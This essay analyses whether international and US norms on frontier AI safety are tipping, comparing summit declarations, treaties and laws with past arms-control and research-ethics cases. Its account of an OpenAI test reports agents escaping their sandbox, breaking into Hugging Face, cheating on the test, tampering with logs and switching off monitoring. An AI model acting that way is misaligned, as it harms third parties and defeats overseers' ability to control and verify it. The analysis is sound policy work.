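The New Delhi Declaration's published totals mix countries with organisations. The list of endorsers contains 87 countries, the EU and a UN fund for agriculture. It omits Costa Rica and Guatemala, which IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports had joined by 24 February. Adding them gives 89 countries, about 25 more than a third.

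This doesn't show that a norm has tipped, because the declaration doesn't specify which actor ought to do what, and so contains no norm in Jurkovich's sense. A government could let its companies release dangerous models without any testing and not violate it. By contrast, the 97 states that endorsed the Brussels declaration on landmines in 1997 committed to negotiating a ban on a weapon that many of them owned.

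The list of endorsers also suggests that the text required little of them. It includes Iran, Israel, Russia and Ukraine. China also endorsed the text, although *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, a newsletter article, quotes a participant who found Chinese attendance "almost nonexistent" because the summit overlapped with the Chinese New Year.

Formal support for the declarations tripled in a little over two years, but the text changed each time, so this was not a cascade, in which more and more states adopt the same norm. The declaration with the most supporters contains the least about safety.

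A stricter count would include only states that legally require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. The largest group is the EU's 27 members, where the AI Act imposes this requirement. They make up 14 percent of UN members and do not include the United States or China.

One defence of vague declarations is that human rights law began in a similar way. Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, points out that governments deliberately started with commitments that many countries joined but that required little of them. However, even the non-binding Universal Declaration of 1948 named things that governments should not do, such as torture, so critics could accuse a particular government of violating it long before any treaty was in force.

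The philosopher Luciano Floridi, in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, offers a way to judge whether a non-binding text is leading towards law. He looks for four features:

- a date for reviewing or ending it
- a timetable for a binding agreement to follow
- specific duties for identifiable actors
- some monitoring or reporting

He finds none of them in the New Delhi declaration and concludes that all four summits mostly produced substitutes for law. He regards the OECD's AI principles as a partial exception, because OECD members review one another's policies and the EU drew on the principles when it wrote the AI Act.

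Floridi says evidence that declarations had made binding agreements more likely would disprove his argument. The Seoul summit is a partial counterexample, because three American states now require the safety frameworks that companies promised there. But those laws codify the companies' promises, not the ministers', so Floridi's assessment of the governments' own texts still looks right.

### The Council of Europe convention

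The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the EU. It adopted its convention on AI in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The Council of Europe (2026) describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

Twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence by late October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database. The signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026.

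The convention takes effect just over three months after five parties have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a Council member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. None of the EU's member countries has signed separately, so the three will probably have to come from the fifteen Council members that have signed, such as Britain, Norway and Ukraine. Even if four more parties ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027. By comparison, the landmine treaty collected forty ratifications in about nine months.

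Unlike the summit declarations, the convention imposes obligations on states. Each party must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. People whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to complain. Parties must report on what they have done, but there are no penalties for doing too little.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what concerns people about frontier AI. The convention does not apply to national defence. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities respect international law. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and lawyers could disagree about whether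 the research exemption would cover a similar incident.

The convention most firmly binds public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party can either apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the duties, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will rely mainly on the AI Act, so its ratification adds little to what AI companies in Europe already have to do.

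If the treaty enters into force, courts and campaigners in more countries will be able to cite it. But it needs only five ratifications, so its entry into force would not be a sign of critical mass.

### The UN panel and the call for red lines

The United Nations has concentrated on advice and discussion. An expert body that reported to the Secretary-General in 2023 and 2024 found that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the main international AI initiatives, while more than a hundred countries had joined none. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, recalls that when governments discussed its ideas in September 2024 there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious.

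They did agree to create a scientific panel and an annual dialogue among governments, which the General Assembly set up unanimously in August 2025. The panel, which first met in July 2026, has forty experts who summarise research but do not recommend policies. Neither body deals with military AI or can make rules. The panel could still help a norm to develop by giving governments a common account of the dangers, as scientific assessments have done for climate change. But Chesterman observes that governments have found it hard to act on climate change even though scientists largely agree about it.

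Creating the two bodies also showed that governments can keep a specific promise. They reaffirmed at the Paris summit that they would start the panel and the dialogue, and they created both six months later.

A more demanding proposal came from outside government in September 2025. As the UN General Assembly's annual high-level meetings began, more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. They suggested bans, such as on giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting systems copy themselves without human permission, but left governments to decide on the final list.

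Each red line forbids a particular act, which makes the red lines much closer to norms than anything in the summit declarations, but also harder to agree on. Matthijs Maas, whose book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* Chesterman reviews, thinks bans on harmful uses have worked better than bans on whole techniques, but he also thinks negotiators struggle to specify the harm. He sees some progress towards keeping AI out of nuclear command. Chesterman thinks the most important missing rule is a ban on AI that people could not control or contain. With less than four weeks left in 2026, governments had not agreed on any list of red lines.

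### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are the critical states for frontier AI because most of the leading developers are in these two countries. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Axios.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese government, in its account of the talks, referred to keeping AI "always under human control". Catherine Thorbecke reported both statements in her column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

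The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the most specific account, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

If both governments confirmed what Bessent reported, it would be a norm, because it would set a requirement for their armies. Without a text, either side can deny having agreed to it, and the word "involved" has no agreed meaning. One government might think an officer has to approve every strike, and the other that an officer only has to switch the system on. Two years earlier, after President Biden met Xi in Lima, the White House had at least published a sentence affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments could quote that sentence, though it was also not binding.

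The channel for reporting incidents may be more useful than the guardrails. Warnings about escaped AI agents could build confidence, as American and Soviet exchanges of data on chemical weapons did, but only if the two governments send them.

### Where a treaty should begin

Some people want willing states to start with an agreement among themselves, as they did with landmines, so that opponents cannot veto it. Maas thinks small, informal groups of like-minded states could help settle new norms. American policy is another reason not to wait for wider agreement. In September 2025, White House adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI.

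The case for starting with the United States and China is that a treaty without them would cover few of the companies that build frontier models. Chesterman notes that in the talks on autonomous weapons, governments more able to deploy such weapons have tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. A coalition of willing countries might therefore consist mostly of those with little to give up. The chemical weapons ban is a precedent for having the two main powers reach agreement first.

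But an agreement between two rivals can be narrow, secret or short-lived. It could also protect their own companies at other countries' expense, and the rest of the world would have no vote on it.

Whether willing states should start without the United States and China depends on the rule. They could begin with rules on testing, reporting and sales, because a large market can set conditions for foreign companies that want to sell there, as the EU already does for American developers. A limit on how powerful models may become needs both the American and Chinese governments, because a company in either country could keep developing its model at home and not sell it in the willing states. A treaty on such a limit without those two governments would mainly put pressure on them to agree.

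### Whether many bodies help or hinder

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) describes the international arrangements for AI as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping bodies with none clearly in charge. Trade, by contrast, has the World Trade Organization at its centre. According to a Council of Europe inventory cited in the paper, international organisations launched 166 AI initiatives between 2015 and 2021, more than national authorities did.

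Floridi thinks the abundance of AI declarations does harm. Each new one announces a historic step, nothing follows, and companies and officials learn to ignore the next. He compares this to the boy who cried wolf, except that the danger is real and people have stopped expecting anyone to deal with it. Campaigners spend their limited time drafting principles instead of pressing for laws, and politicians point to those principles when asked for laws. Powerful companies and states can also choose the forum with the weakest requirements.

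Maas is more hopeful. Chesterman summarizes him as arguing that several bodies can try different approaches and learn from one another, and that having several bodies reflects a world in which no single power can set the rules. Chesterman finds this too optimistic, but he doesn't think a tidier set of institutions would solve the problem. A few companies make the main decisions about frontier AI, and the governments able to constrain those companies have little incentive to work together.

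Floridi's account fits the sequence of summits from Bletchley to New Delhi, but so does the simpler explanation that governments weakened the texts because they did not want to be bound. If so, fewer summits would have led to fewer declarations but no additional binding law. Floridi's evidence comes mainly from research on ignored warnings and from the technology industry's earlier attempts at self-regulation, and neither shows whether AI declarations have reduced support for a treaty.

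Arms control also offers a reason to want more than one forum, since the landmine ban and the Arms Trade Treaty both succeeded after their supporters moved to a forum without a veto. If a single world body for AI worked by consensus, the United States or China could block anything it tried to do. The danger Floridi describes is greatest when governments change forums to avoid a rule rather than to escape a veto on one, and so far governments at the AI summits have had no rule to avoid.

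## What past tipping points had in common, and what AI has and lacks

The table below compares six earlier cases on eight conditions that may help a norm spread and become law. Five come from Finnemore and Sikkink's 1998 model: visible harm, campaigners, a clear rule, fit with older norms and the support of critical actors. The other three (cost, choice of forum and verification) are lessons from the cases themselves. "Critical actors" here includes companies and funding agencies as well as states.

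| Condition | Landmines (1997 treaty) | Chemical weapons (1993 treaty) | Research on people (1974 US law) | Gene splicing (1976 US guidelines) | Autonomous weapons (2026 talks) | Responsible Care (1989 code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Organised campaigners | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Clear rule | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
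| Fit with older norms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support from critical actors | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Low cost or industry support | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forum without a veto | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Workable verification | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

The norms on landmines, chemical weapons, research on people and gene splicing all passed a tipping point, in the loose sense that most of the relevant states or laboratories adopted them. There is no treaty on autonomous weapons, and Responsible Care spread widely without making its members cut pollution faster than other companies.

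None of the four successes met every condition. The landmine treaty has no inspectors, and the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. Diplomats negotiated the chemical weapons treaty in a forum where any state could block it, and companies helped them more than campaign groups did. The push for research review came from a few doctors and officials, and the review boards had only vague standards to apply. Gene splicing had no known victims.

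The only conditions that all four successes fully met were that the rules required little sacrifice and fit older norms. Fit explains little, because Responsible Care and proposed limits on autonomous weapons also fit older norms, and campaigners can nearly always find one to cite. The level of sacrifice explains more. Most of the states that renounced mines hardly needed them, chemical companies did not sell chemical weapons, many hospitals already had review committees by 1974, and the pause on gene splicing covered only a few experiments. Armies, by contrast, want autonomous weapons. Responsible Care also required little sacrifice, which helps explain why so many companies joined. Joining changed little, partly because the program had no clear targets or outside checks.

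Six cases can't settle which of eight conditions matter, and anyone rating the conditions already knows how each case ended. Some ratings depend on when one dates the norm. If the norm of reviewing medical research is dated to 1966, when the Public Health Service made review a condition of funding, it took hold before the public had heard of Tuskegee. Visible harm seems to matter most later, when practice becomes law. Congress acted on medical research after Tuskegee and on toxic emissions after Bhopal, but it dropped its bills on gene splicing.

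AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* includes an excerpt from *Army of None* (2018), in which the defence analyst Paul Scharre finds that complete bans on weapons do better than rules about how armies may use them. European armies kept to a simple rule of "no gas" against one another in the Second World War, but British and German attempts to avoid bombing civilians failed. Scharre also thinks bans are easier when fewer countries have to take part, and that some work without inspections.

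Scharre's main explanation for why armies mostly obeyed bans, which the table omits, is that they feared the enemy would retaliate in kind. Fear of retaliation cannot explain the rules on medical research, and it may be weak for AI too, because rivals may not know when a company has trained a dangerous model in secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of about 10,000 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some got out of their isolated environment, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. Chris Painter, who runs the evaluation group METR, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said the attack grew out of that effort.

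The intrusion did limited damage. It lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua, and no injuries were reported.

Two days after OpenAI announced the break-in, House members unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, a Democrat and a Republican proposed security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). On 29 September, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, asking the court to bar OpenAI's agents from other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Six companies signed the White House accord the same day. California sued OpenAI in November, but Congress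 had still passed nothing by early December.

Lawsuits and pledges came first partly because they need fewer people to agree. An attorney general or a non-profit can sue without a vote, and a company can sign a pledge on its own. A federal statute normally needs both chambers of Congress and the president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that in mid-September President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and House Speaker Mike Johnson said companies "can self-police". Both men opposed restrictions before any company had signed the accord, so the accord is probably not what stopped a law.

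Supporters of a law also disagreed about what it should contain. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). It would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, much as California does. But Roll Call found that pre-emption had made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. Several other bipartisan bills also lacked enough support to reach a vote.

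The kind of harm probably mattered too. Keck and Sikkink thought that bodily harm helps a campaign, but the victim of the break-in was a technology company, and there were no injured people to photograph. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, told the senators that such incidents were "our warning shots". That is an argument about what might happen next, and campaigners against autonomous weapons have found it hard to win with such arguments.

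Existing law offered another route, but *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) found that it may give no clear answer about who is liable. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators' hearing that criminal statutes usually depend on proving human intent, which is difficult when an agent acts by itself. He suggested strict liability, which makes a company pay without proof of fault, for cases where agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman, summarized the idea as "if you break it, you pay for it."

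It is also too early to rule out a statute in response to the break-in. Congress passed the National Research Act two years after the press exposed Tuskegee, and a law on toxic emissions 22 months after Bhopal. China changed its criminal law a little over two years after the announcement of the gene-edited babies. By 5 December 2026, less than five months had passed since the break-in. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, and Smith thinks that could bring a federal standard (*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

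Even a much worse event might not be enough, because a disaster can persuade governments that they need a rule without settling which of them must give something up. After the atomic bombings of 1945, American officials seriously proposed that a United Nations authority should own every uranium mine and every plant that made bomb material. The historical study excerpted by AI Safety Fundamentals finds that fear of another war won the idea wide support, but that such support can be "tenuous and fleeting". The Soviet Union rejected the version the United States put forward.

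### Campaigners and public opinion

Campaigners on AI risk are better organised than they were in 2023, when companies ignored the open letter asking for a six-month pause. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised that letter, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and there was strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon.

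This coalition reaches further across party lines than most. In September 2026, Bannon and Senator Bernie Sanders both appeared at the "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington. Sanders had put a similar demand into a bill that month. The landmine campaign also had celebrities and unlikely allies, but it could show governments the harm mines had already done.

Some of the strongest warnings have come from inside AI companies. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that public attention to AI risk then surged. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left his company, calling its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls.

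Insiders such as Beecher and Buxtun also helped change the rules for research on people. But Buxtun could point to men whom doctors had left untreated, while the best-known resignations over AI came with warnings about the future. Resignations also have a drawback for the campaign, because people who leave can no longer see what a company is doing.

Polls show broad support for stricter rules. In a survey released with the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, 64 percent of American adults said that superhuman AI should not be built until developers could prove it safe, or should never be built. Only 5 percent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute was campaigning for restrictions, so the survey's wording may have favoured that result. But the poll published before the White House accord also found most Americans dissatisfied with the companies' efforts.

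Voters have also shown hostility to AI at the ballot box. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local or state ballot measures. But people oppose data centres for many reasons, including electricity prices and jobs, and Smith notes that AI was rarely the main issue in the campaign. Legislators can respond to that anger without regulating the safety of frontier models. In late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted more and asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards.

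### Clear rules, critical actors and forums

The clearest rules on AI concern disclosure. Anyone can see whether a company has published a safety framework, and critics can name the companies that have not. But there is no agreement on how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop. "No superintelligence" would be harder to apply than "no gas", though it sounds almost as simple. A chemist could identify chlorine, but researchers have no accepted test for detecting during training that a model is about to become superintelligent.

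AI rules fit older norms well, as the rules did in all six earlier cases. People already expect companies to test dangerous products, tell customers the truth and stay out of other people's computers. The non-profit that sued OpenAI didn't need a new principle to argue that hacking is wrong. The fit with older norms makes a court case easier to bring, but it is not enough on its own, as the autonomous weapons campaign shows.

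The critical states are the United States and China, and a few companies are critical in the same sense. Their support is uneven. The largest American developers have accepted disclosure duties, and the accord commits six companies to outside audits, but the US federal government has resisted a statute. Talks between Washington and Beijing have not produced a public text that binds either government.

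Some kinds of AI rule can be made in forums where opponents have no veto. A state legislature or the European Union can outvote opponents and impose duties on companies that want to sell there. Passing a law in Congress is harder because a minority of senators can hold up a bill and the president can veto it. A deal between the United States and China needs both governments to agree.

### What companies ask for and what they pay for

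The chemical industry helped get the weapons treaty ratified in 1997. AI companies are more divided. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. But OpenAI's leaders wanted a stronger version after the break-in.

The companies' leaders and investors have also put large sums into elections through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts but cannot give money directly to candidates. By Stan's account, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races in the 2026 elections. The money came from two rival networks:

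- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described the aim of such spending as blocking state AI rules and punishing legislators who push them.
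- Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Anthropic gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that the money was not for elections.

The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who was running for Congress. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him in the Democratic primary. Bores lost, even though Public First, which supported him, spent more than Leading the Future. His defeat may frighten other legislators who are thinking of writing AI laws. It is weaker evidence of what voters want, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

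The money seems to have had little effect on the general election. Most of the Republicans backed by either network lost. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Observers took this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

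OpenAI and Leading the Future both want a single federal rulebook, so OpenAI's position is less contradictory than it looks. OpenAI has asked Congress to write the state rules into federal law and then pre-empt the states. The two could still disagree about how strict the rulebook should be, which is what matters for safety. Brockman's donations are also his own and may not reflect everything the company wants.

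Anthropic's support for Public First fits the argument that a company which keeps expensive promises will want a law to bind its rivals, though the history of Responsible Care gave that argument little support. The state laws use revenue thresholds to put the heaviest duties on the largest developers, which weakens the objection that a large company can afford to comply with rules that might burden a smaller competitor.

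AI companies therefore do support rules that cost them little. They have accepted publishing frameworks and hiring auditors, and most of the largest already had much of the necessary staff. A rule that kept a finished model off the market would cost far more, and no company has shown that it would support one that blocked its own model.

### What outsiders can check

Developers train the most capable models on very large numbers of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could track this equipment, much as the OPCW tracks chemicals. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global register of advanced chips, checks on who buys them, and ways to confirm where they are after a sale. One of the paper's authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development. The paper also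 proposes chips that would block training runs above a set limit, but it concedes that some of this hardware is not ready.

Counting chips shows only how much computing a company could do. From outside, a data centre used to train a new model may look much like one used to answer customers' questions. Checking anything more specific requires access to the company's records, staff or models.

| Question | What outsiders could examine | What might escape them |
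|---|---|---|
| How much computing power does a company have? | Chip sales, data centres, electricity use | Chips bought secretly or rented through other firms |
| How much did it use to train a model? | Computing records | Altered or missing records |
| Did it follow its safety framework? | Audits, interviews, whistleblowers' reports | Weak rules that the company wrote for itself |
| Did its agents escape control? | Activity logs, network records | Incidents that nobody noticed, or logs that agents changed |
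| Will a model stay safe after release? | Tests on the model | Behaviour that appears only outside tests |

Outside evaluators have begun to get some of this access. After the Hugging Face break-in, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days working on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four outside groups.

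These evaluators can see far more than an auditor who reads published documents, but the companies still control what everyone else sees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement as a result.

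The OPCW also protects trade secrets, so secrecy alone does not make inspection worthless. But its inspectors enter chemical plants under a treaty and report to an organisation of governments. METR's staff were at OpenAI and Anthropic because the companies let them in. After a critical report, a company could choose not to invite an evaluator back unless a law gave them a right to return.

Nobody knows how many incidents companies have missed or kept to themselves. According to The Decoder, METR had documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat at the September hearing, worried that many might never become public. Requiring companies to keep logs would help, because an inspector could then check a company's reports against its records.

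Chemical inspectors may face a factory owner who lies, but inspectors of AI may also face agents that interfere with the evidence. Painter testified that the agents in the July incident had tried to tamper with logs. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. Hobbhahn told senators that one OpenAI model's written reasoning was already partly unintelligible to people in 2025, and that researchers had no reliable fix.

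Rules can spread without perfect verification, as the landmine ban did. But its members could accept some cheating because a few hidden mines in one country did little harm to the others, whereas a secretly trained frontier model could affect people everywhere. Verification today is good enough to support rules on computing power, published frameworks and incident reports, but not to guarantee that a model is under control.

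### AI is useful across the economy

Critics of these comparisons note that no economy depended on landmines or mustard gas. AI's range of uses is closer to electricity's. The study of early nuclear policy that AI Safety Fundamentals excerpts calls nuclear technology a particularly promising case for comparison with a powerful new technology such as AI, but also lists differences. Governments funded early nuclear development, when the technology's commercial value was unclear, whereas private companies lead AI development and expect to profit from it in many industries.

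The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer to this objection. Industry uses chemicals almost everywhere, and many that it needs can also kill people. The convention bans a purpose rather than a list of substances, and inspectors visit ordinary factories without shutting down the industry. AI laws could likewise forbid a few uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and leave most others alone. The state laws in force or about to take effect do not ban any type of model.

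Chemical companies could support the chemical weapons ban because they did not sell the banned product. A rule against misuse would likewise leave an AI company its business, but a limit on how capable a model may be would take away some of what it sells. The most capable model is often the company's main product, and the same skill that finds security flaws for a bank can find them for a thief. The low cost that helped earlier norms therefore applies to only some AI rules.

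### Rules for AI go out of date

A treaty can take years to negotiate, while AI companies release new models every few months. Opponents of a federal statute have pointed out that limits on computing power can become outdated. Better methods let developers reach the same abilities with less computing, and companies keep training larger models. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used for leading models grew about 1.5-billion-fold in fourteen years.

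Past rule-makers faced a smaller version of this problem and found two ways to handle it. They based some rules on purpose. Scharre observes that the ban on blinding lasers covers lasers designed to blind people, not lasers above a certain power, so it doesn't need a new limit whenever the technology improves. They also let an expert body change the details. The National Institutes of Health wrote its guidelines on gene splicing in 1976 and began relaxing them two years later without asking Congress.

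The European Commission can already change the AI Act's computing threshold and add other measures of capability without a new law. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts could lower a threshold when models start to match the test results of earlier leading models using less computing.

Officials who can tighten a flexible rule can also loosen it, and a company that spots a gap may argue about the latest version instead of complying. States that distrust one another may prefer a fixed limit because it is harder to reinterpret. Scharre's evidence favours simple rules for the same reason. A workable compromise would fix the duty, such as assessing a model before release, and let experts update the test that decides which models it covers.

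### A few companies in two countries matter most

The 1998 model counts states, but most countries have no company that builds frontier AI models. A hundred governments could adopt an AI safety norm and change little if the leading American and Chinese developers ignored it. The rule of thumb that norms tip once one-third of states adopt them is therefore almost useless here. Counting the 89 countries that backed the New Delhi declaration is misleading for the same reason.

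Concentration can also make it easier to agree on a rule. Scharre thinks arms control was simpler during the Cold War because only two great powers had to take part. The chemical weapons treaty likewise became possible once the United States and the Soviet Union settled their main differences. Inside one country, a single legislature may be enough, as in California.

The weakness of this reply is that any of the few actors can refuse. At the September hearing, Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet and social media so heavily, would let rogue AI agents run loose. Both may be right, because Beijing has its own reasons to control agents inside China, but those reasons don't require it to stop building more capable models. An agreement on preventing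 escapes may therefore be easier to reach than one on slowing down.

The concentration may also be temporary. Entering AI development costs less than building a nuclear programme did, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. If more companies and countries become able to train dangerous models, an agreement among today's leaders will cover less of the risk. Governments would then need a wider treaty, and the support of states that now have little influence would matter much more.
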